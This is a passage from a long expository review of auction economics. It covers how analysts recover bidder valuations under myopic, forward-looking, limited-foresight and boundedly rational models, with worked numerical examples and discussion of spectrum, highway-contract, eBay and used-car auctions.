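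They treat the similarity of the four results as a sign of robustness. But all four give the same number of additional people covered, 3,331,585, even though the number of high-commitment licences varies from 462 to 488. This makes it doubtful that the coverage figure responds properly to changes in the allocation.

### Is myopia sufficient?

Jalili Shani and colleagues conclude that a model with minimal assumptions about behaviour is "sufficient to generate reliable counterfactual predictions". Their main evidence is that the simulations closely match the real auctions, but much of that match follows from how they built the model. They chose the valuations so that, apart from any slack, each bidder's real final bundle would be its best choice at the real final prices. They also excluded products that the bidder never requested. A simulation that ends near the real prices will therefore tend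 to produce the real allocation. This makes the match much less surprising than it looks, though it was not completely guaranteed, since several simulated prices ended lower than the real ones.

They acknowledge that using the same data to fit and check the model "comes close to overfitting". They reply that they want to predict what would have happened in this auction under different rules, so the model need not apply to other auctions. The 3500 MHz exercise does not resolve the problem, because its valuations also come from the bids it is meant to reproduce. They describe the exercise as a robustness check and concede that it is not a true test on new data.

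Their reply is unconvincing because a counterfactual auction presents bidders with new prices and new versions of each licence, and a model can match the old choices for the wrong reasons. Demand reduction is a simple example. In the earlier auction of two units, bidders who valued a first unit at 10 and a second at 8 could each ask for one unit from the start and pay nothing. The linear program applied to these bids gives a lower bound of 0 on each bidder's value for a unit, and it leaves out the two-unit bundle because nobody asked for it. The simulation still reproduces the winners, the price and the length of the auction perfectly.

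Suppose the seller is considering a minimum price of 5. The model predicts that neither bidder would buy anything, but each would actually buy one unit, and the seller would earn 10. Prices in the Canadian auctions rose far above their starting level, so an error this large is unlikely there. But if a firm asked for fewer blocks to keep prices down, the model would still understate how much the firm valued additional blocks.

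Smoothing the bids also makes myopia look more accurate. Jalili Shani and colleagues argue that a myopic bidder would never return to a product after reducing its demand, so they treat such reversals as strategic. But with several products for sale, a straightforward bidder may want to return, like the bidder choosing between a large and a small licence in the earlier example. Smoothing can therefore remove straightforward bids as well as strategic ones. Jalili Shani and colleagues also smooth the bids for a practical reason, which is that reversals would make some of the program's constraints impossible to satisfy.

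The counterfactual also assumes that bidders would be myopic under rules that create new opportunities for strategy. A firm could keep asking for the high version of a licence while its price wasn't rising, which would push up the price of the low version for its rivals. Jalili Shani and colleagues say that the design would lead firms to reveal their construction costs truthfully, but the simulation can't show that real firms would do this because it assumes that simulated firms choose truthfully.

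They recognise some of these limits. They say that real bidders may look ahead, and suggest adding limited foresight or learning to the model. They also propose using the recovered valuations to compute equilibria, which would help show whether the outcome would still hold if bidders acted strategically.

A harder test would estimate valuations from the first 40 rounds and predict the remaining 24. Success would be more impressive than the current fit, because the program would not have used the final bundles. But even this test might miss demand reduction, as a consistency test can.

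## Recovering valuations when bidders are assumed to look ahead

A forward-looking bidder's bid depends on what the item is worth to it and on what it would give up by winning. To recover the valuation, economists have to estimate the bidder's continuation values and correct for them. They can do this from bid records, often without solving for an equilibrium, but they first have to assume how much bidders care about the future and what bidders expect from it.

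### What a myopic reading gets wrong

In the earlier example with two items and three bidders, forward-looking bidders bid half their valuations in the first auction, so a bid of 0.4 comes from a valuation of 0.8. An analyst who assumes myopia takes the valuation to be 0.4. For a single auction of one item with three such bidders, the analyst then predicts an average price of 0.25, when the correct average is 0.50.

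An analyst who can follow individual bidders can detect the mistake in the second auction. A bidder with a valuation of 0.8 who loses the first auction bids 0.8 in the second, so an analyst who assumes myopia would infer that its valuation had doubled. Real records rarely allow such a clear check, because the items differ and there is often no last auction.

### Adding the future to the bidding formula

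*Estimation of a Dynamic Auction Game* (Jofre-Bonet and Pesendorfer, 2003) was the first paper to estimate a model of this kind, using data on highway contracts in California. Firms bid the payment they want for the work and the lowest bid wins, so the analyst recovers costs instead of valuations. A firm that wins takes on a backlog, which may raise its costs on later contracts.

Suppose a firm with cost c considers raising its bid b by a dollar. It earns a dollar more whenever it still wins. But with some small probability H, given that it was winning before, it now loses to a rival. It then gives up b − c, but it keeps the capacity it would have used. As before, let W and L be its continuation values after winning and losing, and let β be the discount factor, the weight it puts on payoffs from the next auction onwards. At the best bid the gain and the loss are equal, which gives

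c = b − 1/H − β(L − W).

The first two terms on the right are the static formula, rewritten for an auction in which the lowest bid wins. The last term is the opportunity cost of winning. Since a rival's backlog also affects future competition, L averages over the rivals to whom the firm might narrowly lose.

The records contain neither L nor W, but the same condition helps the analyst find them. It implies that winning is worth exactly 1/H more to the firm than narrowly losing. The firm's expected total payoff is therefore the discounted value of losing plus its average gain from the chance of winning, and the analyst can calculate that gain from bids.

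For example, suppose a contract keeps a firm busy only during the next auction. The firm wins 30 per cent of auctions when it is free and 10 per cent when it is busy, and 1/H is always $20,000. The chance of winning is worth $6,000 per auction to a free firm and $2,000 to a busy one. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of being free satisfies V = 6,000 + 0.9V, so V is $60,000. Being busy is worth 2,000 + 0.9 × 60,000 = $56,000, because a busy firm that loses is free next time. The opportunity cost of winning is 0.9 × 4,000 = $3,600, so a firm that bids $500,000 has a cost of $476,400. An analyst who assumed myopia would infer a cost of $480,000. Foresight accounts for $3,600 of the firm's $23,600 mark-up, or about 15 per cent.

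The analyst assumes that firms play an equilibrium and infers their strategies from the records, and therefore does not have to solve for those strategies.

Jofre-Bonet and Pesendorfer found that firms bid less aggressively when they had a lot of unfinished work. This shows that contracts are linked over time, but not that firms look ahead, because a myopic firm would also ask for more money if its backlog made today's job more expensive.

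### Several contracts at once

Jofre-Bonet and Pesendorfer assumed that contracts auctioned on the same day do not affect each other's costs, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that contracts won on different days do. Gentry and colleagues (2023) let contracts in the same round interact but assumed that firms are myopic. Altmann, in *Identification and Estimation of a Dynamic Multi-Object Auction Game*, allows for both forward-looking firms and interaction between contracts in the same round. He applies the model to Michigan, where the transport department auctions around 35 highway contracts at once, roughly every fortnight.

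When a firm bids on several contracts, its bids alone no longer determine its costs. With two contracts, the analyst has two conditions like the one above but three unknowns: the cost of each contract alone and the saving or extra cost from doing both. Gentry and colleagues get the missing information from variables such as rivals' characteristics, which change how a firm bids without changing its costs. This doesn't work for forward-looking firms, because rivals' backlogs affect their continuation values. Altmann uses the firm's own backlog instead. If contracts are substitutes, for instance, a firm should bid more aggressively when it has little work. Comparing its bids at many levels of backlog gives the analyst the missing conditions.

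Altmann first estimates how likely each bid is to win, and then estimates the payoff from each combination of contracts almost as if firms were myopic. He calls the result a "pseudo-payoff" because it is the current payoff plus the discounted continuation value. He then works out the continuation value from the bids and the pseudo-payoffs, and subtracts it to get the current payoff.

An analyst who assumes bidders are myopic recovers their pseudo-payoffs but interprets them as valuations. This error is harmless for some purposes. If Michigan changed its rules for a single round, continuation values would stay the same, and pseudo-payoffs would be enough to predict the bids. A permanent change would also alter continuation values, so the analyst would need to know valuations and continuation values separately.

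Altmann finds that, among paving firms, a one-standard-deviation increase in a firm's backlog of asphalt work raises its cost for a concrete contract by around 10 per cent and lowers its cost for an asphalt contract by about the same amount. Winning asphalt work can therefore improve a firm's prospects in later asphalt auctions. L − W is then negative, and a myopic analysis underestimates the firm's costs instead of overestimating them.

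Altmann also simulates what would happen if Michigan auctioned its contracts one after another. Construction costs rise by 9 per cent, mainly because firms no longer see all the contracts together and can't concentrate on the ones that suit them best. But competition appears fiercer, so the department pays only about 1 per cent more. The 9 per cent rise is large enough to take seriously, but the 1 per cent rise could easily change sign under a different discount factor or equilibrium. Altmann acknowledges that a game this complicated may have no equilibrium or more than one.

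### Online markets with too many rivals to follow

A highway firm can track its main competitors' backlogs, but a buyer on eBay faces a changing set of strangers, and no model could describe what each of them knows about the others. In *Dynamic Demand Estimation in Auction Markets*, Backus and Lewis (2025) instead assume that each buyer behaves as though it faced the long-run distribution of rival bids. In their model, buyers want one unit each, keep the same valuations while they stay in the market, and leave when they win.

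With a single product and second-price auctions, this assumption leads to a simple formula. Let r be the probability that a losing buyer is still in the market for the next auction, and let M be the highest rival bid. A buyer bids its valuation minus the value of staying in the market, so b − M is what it gains by winning instead of losing. Let A be the average of this gain over all auctions, counting auctions it loses as zero. If V is the value of being in the market, then V = A + rV, and therefore

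v = b + rA/(1 − r).

Suppose M is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and half of losing buyers stay. A buyer who bids 60 wins 60 per cent of the time with an average gain of 30, so A is 18 and the valuation is 78. A buyer who bids 20 has an A of 2 and a valuation of 22. A myopic analysis therefore understates the first valuation by 18 and the second by only 2. *A Demand System for a Dynamic Auction Market with Directed Search* (Backus and Lewis, 2012), an earlier version of the study, makes the general point that ignoring the option to wait distorts valuations most for the buyers who value the goods most. The error also depends heavily on r. If 80 per cent of losing buyers stay, the bid of 60 implies a valuation of 132.

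When there are several products, the earlier version recovers all of a buyer's valuations if the records include at least one bid by that buyer on each product. But only buyers who keep losing appear in the records that often, so they are not typical, and the analyst has to reweight them.

The model also explains why a large seller might commit to a reserve price. In a second-price auction, a reserve that applies only today doesn't change the bid of anyone willing to pay it. A permanent reserve makes waiting less attractive, so buyers bid more now, an effect that a static model leaves out. In the example, a permanent reserve of 40 would lead the buyer with a valuation of 78 to raise its bid from 60 to about 65, even if its rivals did not change theirs. Backus and Lewis find that large sellers can raise their revenue this way.

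*How Efficient Are Decentralized Auction Platforms* applies a similar approach to Kindle sales on eBay. Solving the model with a finite number of bidders is computationally intractable, so the study replaces them with a continuum and proves that this is a good approximation. It finds that the Kindle goes to the wrong buyer in just over a third of the auctions, which loses 13.5 per cent of the total possible gains from trade.

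These shortcuts suit markets where no single bidder matters much. They ignore what rivals learn from a bid. Backus and Lewis expect this learning to be important when there are only a few strategic bidders, as in auctions of distressed financial assets.

### Bounds that need no equilibrium

Even in the example with three bidders, an analyst who infers a valuation of 0.8 from a bid of 0.4 must assume both that bidders look ahead and that they all follow one particular equilibrium. That equilibrium is weak, so a bidder with a valuation of 0.9 could also bid 0.4 without lowering its expected payoff.

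*Partial Identification of the Valuation Distribution in Sequential English Auctions* (Kim, Kim and Pal, 2026) avoids choosing an equilibrium by recovering a range of valuations. It adapts Haile and Tamer's bounds for single ascending auctions and keeps their assumption that bidders never bid above their valuations. Haile and Tamer also assume that bidders never let a rival win at a price they are willing to beat, but a forward-looking bidder may do so while waiting for a better deal. The paper replaces this with a weaker assumption, that a losing bidder expects at least as much from later auctions as it would have gained by outbidding the winner.

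Suppose a used car sells for $5,000, and the next car is worth 60 per cent as much to each dealer. A losing dealer who values the first car at v could have gained about v − 5,000 by outbidding the winner, but chose to wait. The dealer's payoff from the next car cannot exceed that car's full value, 0.6v. So v − 5,000 is at most 0.6v, and v is at most $12,500. If bidding on the next car starts at $2,000, the limit falls to $7,500. Under Haile and Tamer's original assumptions, the limit would be $5,000.

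The upper limit is tight when the next car is much worse than the first, and it loosens as the two get closer in quality. If the cars are identical, as in the example with three bidders, the first auction gives no upper limit.

Kim and colleagues apply the method to Cars and Bids, an American website for enthusiasts' cars, and to a wholesale car market in Suwon, South Korea, which offered a median of 733 cars a day in 2001–02. They estimate the distribution of bidders' valuations, adjusted for the quality of the car.

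| | Suwon | Cars and Bids |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between bounds, in percentage points | 3 to 11 | 12 to 18 |
| Average width of 95% confidence intervals | 5 to 14 | 15 to 21 |

The ranges cover different types of car. The bounds are surprisingly narrow for such weak assumptions, but in Suwon most of the precision comes from the last sale of the day in each category. For those sales, Kim and colleagues assume that waiting is worth nothing. Using those sales alone gives gaps of 3 to 13 points. The assumption about waiting is questionable because the auction house held sales every week, so a dealer who missed the last sedan could come back for another.

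Cars and Bids has no last auction, so the bounds depend on which later auction a buyer is assumed to be waiting for. Kim and colleagues use the next auction in which the same buyer took part, provided that the car was less valuable. A buyer who had hoped for something better could have a higher valuation than the bounds allow. The data also contradict the model in places, because the highest bid each person ever made gives a separate limit on valuations that conflicts with the sequential bounds for some values. Kim and colleagues suspect that many bidders are not serious. The median auction attracts 14 bidders, of whom perhaps 8 really compete, and allowing for this widens the gaps to between 15 and 29 points.

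### What the bounds can settle

Kim and colleagues estimate that the option to wait lowers the price of the first of two cars in Suwon by 8 to 11 per cent. In their formula, the reduction equals the value of the next car multiplied by the average gap between the second- and third-highest valuations. In the example with three bidders, this gap is 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25, the same amount by which looking ahead lowered the first price. The effect is smaller in Suwon because dozens of dealers compete, so neighbouring valuations are closer together.

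This estimate is less robust than the bounds behind it, because its formula assumes a two-auction equilibrium and the bounds were meant to avoid that kind of assumption. The range of 8 to 11 per cent also compares only the two extreme distributions of valuations. Distributions between them can have a larger or smaller gap between the second- and third-highest valuations. For manual petrol cars other than sedans, Kim and colleagues' own bounds on the reduction are 43,000 and 580,000 won, or about 1 to 19 per cent of a price between 3.1 and 3.7 million won.

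The bounds are also too wide to determine a reserve price for Cars and Bids. In three of the five groups of cars, a seller maximising worst-case revenue would set a moderately high reserve, while a seller who assumed the most favourable distribution would choose the lowest reserve considered. Both calculations treat the sale as a single auction with no option to wait, so they leave out the effect that Backus and Lewis describe, in which a permanent reserve changes bids.

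### Can bids separate foresight from values?

A weakness of the methods that recover exact valuations is that the analyst has to supply the discount factor. Altmann treats it as known. Backus and Lewis use the chance of leaving the market in its place, and note in the earlier version of their paper that any additional discounting would also have to be known. In the highway example, a discount factor of 0.9 gives a cost of $476,400, 0.5 gives $478,000, and myopia gives $480,000. All three fit the $500,000 bid equally well, so the fit is not evidence for any of them.

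Beliefs cause the same difficulty. Suppose a bidder in the two-auction example looks ahead but is too pessimistic, expecting the second auction to be worth a quarter of its valuation instead of half. It then bids three-quarters of its valuation in the first auction, so a bid of 0.4 implies a valuation of 0.53. Neugebauer and Pezanis-Christou's laboratory bidders seemed to shade their bids for the future, but not enough. For such bidders, the myopic and fully forward-looking estimates are useful lower and upper limits on the valuation. These limits would not contain the valuations of the people in Wang's experiment who bid zero in early auctions, because both estimates would be zero.

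To separate foresight from values, an analyst needs something that changes a bidder's future prospects without changing what the current item is worth to the bidder. The listings in Zeithammer's eBay study are a good example. The last auction in a sequence is another, if bidders keep the same valuations throughout, and an unexpected cancellation of later sales would also work. A highway firm's backlog is much less useful because it affects the cost of today's contract as well as the firm's prospects. On eBay, the analyst can estimate how often losing buyers return, though a buyer who has stopped bidding may still be watching for a bargain.

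Kim and colleagues' bounds on valuations avoid part of this problem because they allow for any degree of patience. Myopic and very patient bidders both satisfy the two assumptions behind the bounds. An analyst therefore can't use the bounds to tell which kind of bidder produced the data, but would need to know that to predict how bids would respond to a permanent change in the rules.

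## Modelling bidders who look a few steps ahead

A bidder with limited foresight looks ahead a fixed number of steps, k, and ignores or guesses what follows. A myopic bidder has k = 0. The modeller has to choose k, how the bidder values its position after k steps, and what it expects rivals to do until then. The last two choices can matter as much as k.

### Three items and four bidders

Suppose a seller sells three identical items one after another in second-price auctions. Four bidders want one item each, and each bidder's valuation is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. As before, each bidder assumes it is tied with its strongest rival and bids its valuation minus the payoff it expects if it loses.

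In the first auction, a myopic bidder with valuation v bids v. A bidder with k = 1 foresees the second auction but treats it as the last, and expects its rivals to do the same. If it ties with a rival in the first auction and loses, that rival leaves with the item. The two remaining rivals have valuations below v, and the bidder expects them to bid those valuations in the second auction. The higher of their bids is 2v/3 on average, so the bidder expects a payoff of v/3 from losing and bids 2v/3 in the first auction. A bidder with k = 2 foresees all three auctions and bids v/3, as in the full equilibrium.

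In the second auction, bidders with k = 1 take the third and last auction into account, so they bid v/2, as fully forward-looking bidders do. Everyone bids v in the third auction.

| Expected price | First auction | Second auction | Third auction | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic bidders | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| k = 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| k = 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

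Letting bidders look one step ahead removes two-thirds of the myopic model's revenue error. Prices still fall at first, and level off only once bidders can look ahead as far as the last auction.

The bidder with k = 1 wrongly expects its rivals to bid their full valuations in the second auction, when they will bid only half. If it knew this, it would expect to pay only v/3 in the second auction, and so would bid v/3 in the first. It would not need to think about the third auction, because its rivals' bids in the second already take the third into account. Even a bidder who looks no steps ahead would bid v/3 if it put the right value, 2v/3, on losing.

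### Beliefs about rivals and the distant future

The same mistake about rivals is part of the standard definition of lookahead search. Mirrokni, Thain and Vetta (2018), in *On the Implications of Lookahead Search in Game Playing*, count the player's own move as the first step, so their myopic player has k = 1. A player who looks two moves ahead assumes that the next player will look only one move ahead, because the rival's search has to fit inside the first player's. But on its turn the rival also looks two moves ahead, so it may make a move the first player did not expect. Mantovani (2012), in *Essays in Forward Looking Behavior in Strategic Interactions*, also assumes that each later mover sees one step less. He values a position at the horizon by a simple rule, such as the average of all the payoffs still possible from there.

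In *Learning to Play Limited Forecast Equilibria* (Jehiel, 1998), two players take turns in a game that repeats forever. Each chooses the action with the highest average payoff over its horizon and ignores payoffs beyond it. Its forecasts of the moves within that horizon must be correct, including forecasts of what would follow actions it decides against. A later version, *Limited foresight may force cooperation* (Jehiel, 2001), lets a player's assessment of payoffs beyond the horizon depend on a random "state of mind". *Bounded Foresight Equilibrium in Large Dynamic Economies with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) models large economies in which people assume that conditions stay constant after N periods and use a fixed continuation value.

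Jehiel uses learning to justify the assumption that players forecast correctly. Each player starts with several forecasting rules and loses confidence in those that fail. Players also make occasional mistakes, and as these become rarer, play almost surely ends up in a limited forecast equilibrium. Such learning is plausible for advertisers who meet in the same auction thousands of times, but much less so for telecom firms that bid for spectrum every few years.

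*Limited Foresight Equilibrium* (Rampal, 2022) models players who differ in foresight and are unsure how far ahead their opponents see. A player cannot see the stages beyond its own horizon, but its beliefs about its opponents' foresight change as the game proceeds. *Opponent's Foresight and Optimal Choices* (Rampal, 2020) reports two experiments in which expert players took advantage of opponents who were bad at reasoning backwards from the end of a game. They did so both when told that an opponent was inexperienced and when they had to infer it from earlier play.

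Bidders would find this inference harder, because they don't know each other's valuations. In the example, a first bid of 0.3 could come from a myopic bidder with a valuation of 0.3, a bidder with k = 1 and a valuation of 0.45, or a bidder with k = 2 and a valuation of 0.9.

### Does foresight improve advertising auctions?

Mirrokni and colleagues apply lookahead search to auctions in which advertisers bid for ranked slots. Higher slots attract more clicks, and each advertiser pays the next-lower bid for each click. With myopic bidders, an equilibrium can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the maximum total value. The results are much better if each advertiser also considers one move by a rival. If each expects the move that would hurt it most, every equilibrium ranks the advertisers in the order that maximizes total value. If each instead expects a move by a randomly chosen advertiser,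 every equilibrium achieves at least some fixed share of that maximum.

This comparison overstates the benefit of foresight. The very bad myopic equilibria require some advertisers to bid more than their valuations, whereas the results for lookahead assume "balanced" bids. A balanced bid is the highest an advertiser can make without risking a loss if the advertiser above it drops to just below its bid. Mirrokni and colleagues prove that, with balanced bids, a myopic advertiser placed directly above one with a higher valuation would prefer the lower slot. Myopic advertisers who use balanced bids can therefore be in equilibrium only in the efficient order, so foresight isn't needed to make the equilibrium efficient.

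Foresight can do slight harm. In one of the paper's examples, the advertisers' valuations from the top slot to the bottom are 82, 83, 100 and 93, and the slots attract 35, 26, 25 and 20 clicks. This arrangement is an equilibrium for advertisers who expect a random move next, and it loses about 2.5 per cent of the possible value. It is not an equilibrium for myopic advertisers, because the one with a valuation of 83 would gain by moving down a slot. In some other games Mirrokni and colleagues study, extra foresight can make outcomes arbitrarily bad.

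### Selling to buyers with different foresight

A seller usually doesn't know how far ahead its buyers look, although this affects how much it can earn from them. Suppose one buyer draws a new valuation between 0 and 1 for each of many items. If the buyer is myopic, the seller's best price is 0.5, which earns 0.25 per item on average. A very forward-looking buyer would pay almost 0.5 per item, its average valuation, to avoid being shut out of later sales.

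In *Dynamic First Price Auctions Robust to Heterogeneous Buyers*, Agrawal, Balkanski and colleagues (2019) design a repeated first-price auction for an unknown mixture of myopic and forward-looking buyers. The reserve price depends on each buyer's history, and buyers who have recently won many items must sit out for a while so that others get a chance. The auction earns at least a fixed fraction of a benchmark equal to the most a seller could earn from the myopic buyers alone plus an upper limit on what it could earn from the forward-looking ones.

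The proof requires myopic and forward-looking buyers only to avoid strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. It does not assume an equilibrium, which may not exist when buyers differ so much. But a buyer counts as forward-looking only if they look ahead by a number of rounds that grows in proportion to the number of buyers, so the guarantee may leave out a buyer who looks two rounds ahead in a market with fifty others.

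### Bidding against a price forecast

A bidder in an auction with many rounds can forecast the final prices instead of tracing every possible sequence of bids. *Bidding efficiently in Simultaneous Ascending Auctions with budget and eligibility constraints* (Pacaud, Bechler and Coupechoux, 2023) tests this method in auctions where each licence has its own rising price and bidding ends when nobody makes a new bid.

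In each round, the bidder chooses the bundle whose value exceeds its forecast final price by the most. If the price it would have to pay for a licence is above the forecast, it uses that price instead. A forecast of zero for every licence therefore gives straightforward bidding. Bidding against the forecast is optimal if the forecast is correct and the bidder's own bids don't affect final prices.

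Suppose two licences are for sale. Bidder 1 wants either one and values it at 12. Bidder 2 values the pair at 20 and a single licence at nothing. If both bid straightforwardly, bidder 2 runs into the exposure problem and wins the pair for 22 or 23, at a loss. If bidder 2 had forecast a final price of 10 for each licence, it would have expected no profit from the pair and stayed out.

Pacaud and colleagues calculate the forecast by simulation. They start with a forecast of zero, simulate the auction with everyone bidding against it, average the resulting prices into the forecast, and repeat. In the example, the forecast settles at 10 for each licence. Bidder 2 then stays out and the prices end at 1 and 0, so the forecast is badly wrong, but it is still useful because it keeps bidder 2 from making a loss. The forecast settled in every auction they tried, but they have not proved that it always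 does.

A bidder that forecasts final prices can still miss the gains from demand reduction, because it assumes it cannot affect those prices. Suppose two bidders value each of two licences at 10, and one of them can spend only 8. The richer bidder can win both licences for 8 each and gain 4, or let its rival have one and gain about 10. In tests of auctions like this, bidders using straightforward bidding or either of two forecasting methods always tried to win both licences.

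### Searching through future rounds

Monte Carlo tree search can find the better plan because it simulates how rivals respond to each bid. It is a method from game-playing programs, whose connection with limited foresight Jehiel (2003) reviews. The version by Pacaud and colleagues builds a tree of possible future rounds by repeating four steps:

1. Starting from the current round, follow a path through the tree. At each point, every bidder chooses the bid that has done best for it in earlier simulations, with a bonus for bids it has rarely tried.
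2. At the end of the path, add a new position with at most 20 possible bids per bidder. One is to make no bid, and the others are those that look most profitable at the forecast prices.
3. Simulate the rest of the auction with everyone bidding against slightly different price forecasts.
4. Use the final payoffs to update the record of every bid on the path.

After 150 seconds, the program makes the bid with the best average result. The tree reaches fewer than ten rounds ahead, and the program values the position where the tree stops by simulating the rest of the auction. To discourage risky bids, the program counts each dollar of loss as eight dollars.

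Pacaud and colleagues compared the methods in 1,000 simulated auctions with four bidders and eleven licences. When everyone bid straightforwardly, the average payoff was negative, and the average price was about three times as high as when everyone used tree search. No bidder using tree search made a loss against others using it, and only 4.4 per cent did against straightforward bidders. The best forecasting method gave an average payoff of 10.8 when everyone used it, compared with about 12.2 for tree search. But forecasters gave up most of their bidding rights in the first round, so a single bidder could raise its payoff from 10.8 to 21.5 by switching to tree search.

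Straightforward bidders were at a particular disadvantage in these auctions because many licences were worth more together than apart. The bidders also knew each other's valuations and budgets, which made it easier for tree-search bidders to divide the licences at low prices.

In *Bidding efficiently in Simultaneous Ascending Auctions with incomplete information*, Pacaud, Bechler and Coupechoux (2024) removed this second advantage in auctions with three bidders and nine licences. They tried three ways of handling uncertainty about rivals: assuming average valuations and budgets, running a separate search for each of nine guesses and taking a vote, and drawing a new guess for each simulation in a single search. All three gave higher payoffs than straightforward bidding and forecasting at every level of uncertainty tested. Switching from one method to another never raised a bidder's payoff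 by more than 6 per cent, so averaging did almost as well as the more elaborate methods. Greater uncertainty raised prices because bidders found it harder to coordinate.

Two of the three researchers work for the telecom company Orange, and they designed the program to bid well. Their results show that foresight can be profitable but are not evidence that real firms bid this way.

### Can a free choice of k explain anything?

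A model that lets the analyst choose k after seeing the bids risks fitting any bids at all. In the example with three items, any first bid up to 1/3 fits all three values of k if the valuation is unknown. Later auctions narrow the choice, since under k = 1 the average price should fall once and then stay level. But the analyst can also adjust the value of the final position and the bidder's beliefs about rivals, and in this example a bidder with k = 1 and correct beliefs bids exactly like one with k = 2. The analyst therefore needs evidence about k from a source other than the bids.

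Mantovani measured how far ahead people look in a laboratory game. Two players start at position 1 and take turns moving forward one to six places, and whoever reaches 66 wins a prize. A player who reaches 59 is certain to win, because the rival can't reach 66 in one move but has to leave it within reach. The same reasoning makes 52, 45 and every seventh position before them winning targets. Mantovani added a smaller prize at position 40 in half the sessions. Players also earned a bonus for correctly claiming in advance that they would win a prize, with larger bonuses for earlier claims.

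The game measures foresight without assumptions about how players value distant positions. Until a prize is close enough for a player to foresee, every position offers the same possible outcomes, so any reasonable rule gives them all the same value.

Most of the 96 students seemed to see between two and four moves ahead. Early in the game, around 80 per cent of those who could have reached a winning target failed to do so, little better than the 83 per cent expected from random moves. Most worked out how to win the small prize before the large one, and claimed it earlier. They spent about ten seconds on a typical early decision, but around thirty when a prize was a few moves away. *Limited backward induction* (Mantovani, 2015), a later version of the study, reports that a few players tried to exploit their opponents' limited foresight.

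These estimates make very large values of k implausible for beginners, but k can change with experience. In the sessions with one prize, about 40 per cent of Mantovani's students played perfectly by the last games. *Experience and insight in the race game* (2010) also finds that people learn to plan for distant rewards and can apply what they learn to a related game. High stakes don't guarantee foresight, though. *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction* (Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues, 2024) studies more than 40 years of the American game show *The Price Is Right*. Its results suggest that many contestants try only to beat the next contestant and ignore any who follow.

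It is also unclear what should count as a step in an auction. Looking two to four auctions ahead is full foresight when three items are for sale, but looking two to four rounds ahead covers very little of Canada's 98-round spectrum auction. A bidding team might instead think in stages, with one stage ending when a weaker rival drops out. A modeller who takes k from laboratory experiments should therefore define a step before looking at the bids, and check whether the conclusions hold under a different definition.

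## Modelling bidders who reason imperfectly about rivals

A bidder can look ahead without thinking hard about rivals, as when an eBay buyer bids less because another copy goes on sale tomorrow but gives no thought to how other buyers choose their bids. A bidder in a single first-price auction may think hard about rivals without considering future auctions. An equilibrium bidder correctly predicts the distribution of rivals' bids. Economists have several models of bidders who predict it wrongly, or who predict it correctly and still make mistakes. These models can imply very different valuations for the same bid.

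### Levels of reasoning

In a level-k model, a level-0 bidder does not think about rivals and might bid at random. A level-1 bidder makes the best reply to level-0 rivals, a level-2 bidder to level-1 rivals, and so on. The number k counts steps of reasoning about rivals, not steps ahead in time.

Suppose two bidders compete in a first-price auction, and the probability that a bidder's valuation is below v is v², for v between 0 and 1, so high valuations are more common than low ones. If the rival bids two-thirds of its valuation, a bid of b wins with probability (3b/2)². The expected payoff of a bidder with valuation v is (v − b)(3b/2)², which is largest at b = 2v/3, so bidding two-thirds of one's valuation is an equilibrium.

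In a first-price auction, two bidders each have a valuation between 0 and 1 that is below x with probability x². A level-1 bidder expects its rival to bid at random, with any bid between 0 and 1 equally likely. A bid of b then wins with probability b, so a level-1 bidder with valuation v maximises (v − b)b and bids v/2. A level-2 bidder expects its rival to be level-1 and so to bid half its valuation. A bid of b, up to 1/2, then wins with probability (2b)², so the level-2 bidder bids 2v/3 or 1/2, whichever is lower. It has no reason to bid more than 1/2, which already beats every level-1 bid.

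| Type of bidder | Bid | Bid if v = 0.6 | Bid if v = 0.9 | Expected revenue from two such bidders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 2v/3 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Level 1 | v/2 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Level 2 | Smaller of 2v/3 and 1/2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

Bids do not move smoothly towards equilibrium as the level of reasoning rises. Level-2 bidders with valuations above 0.75 all bid exactly 1/2, so a level-3 bidder can beat them all by bidding a cent more. This is worthwhile for any valuation above about 0.56, so the level-3 bid jumps at that point from 0.37 to just over 0.50.

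Level-1 bidders bid too little in this example, but people in laboratory first-price auctions usually bid too much. The direction of the error depends on the distribution of valuations. If the probability of a valuation below v is √v, so that low valuations are more common, the equilibrium bid is v/3 and a level-1 bidder bids too much, since it still bids v/2. The error also depends on how level-0 bidders behave. If a level-0 bidder in the original example bids its own valuation, a level-1 bidder wins with probability b² and bids 2v/3, as in equilibrium.

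When valuations are uniform, all these predictions coincide. With two bidders, a level-1 bidder bids v/2, a level-2 bidder responds with the same bid, and v/2 is also the equilibrium bid. Most experiments with known valuations have used uniform distributions, so researchers cannot tell from their data which level people reason at, or whether they play an equilibrium.

The cognitive hierarchy model assumes that a level-k bidder expects its rivals to be a mixture of all lower levels. The weight on level j is usually proportional to τʲ/j!, where τ is the average level in the population. If τ is 1.5, a level-2 bidder gives levels 0 and 1 weights of 1 and 1.5, so it expects 40 per cent of rivals to be level 0 and 60 per cent to be level 1. In the example, a level-2 bidder with a valuation of 0.6 bids 0.38, slightly less than the 0.40 it would bid if it expected only level-1 rivals.

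### Mistakes and the winner's curse

Bidders in the quantal response model, introduced earlier, have correct beliefs but make mistakes, especially cheap ones. The usual version makes the probability of a bid proportional to

exp(λ × expected payoff from that bid).

If λ is zero, bids are random, and as λ grows, bidders almost always choose the best bid. Suppose a bidder in the example has a valuation of 0.6 and faces a rival who bids 2v/3. Bids of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50 give expected payoffs of 0.061, 0.072 and 0.056. If λ is 50, the bidder makes about 57 bids of 0.30 and 45 bids of 0.50 for every 100 bids of 0.40. Bidding 0.10 too low is more common here because it reduces the expected payoff less than bidding 0.10 too high. In a full quantal response equilibrium, the rival makes mistakes too, and each bidder allows for them.

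Cursed equilibrium applies to items whose value bidders can only estimate, such as oil leases. The winner usually has the highest estimate, which is probably too high, and bidders who fail to allow for this suffer the winner's curse. A cursed bidder predicts the distribution of rivals' bids correctly but underestimates how much those bids reveal about rivals' estimates. It values the item at

(1 − χ) × (expected value given its own estimate and just winning) + χ × (expected value given its own estimate alone),

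where χ lies between 0, for an equilibrium bidder, and 1, for a fully cursed one.

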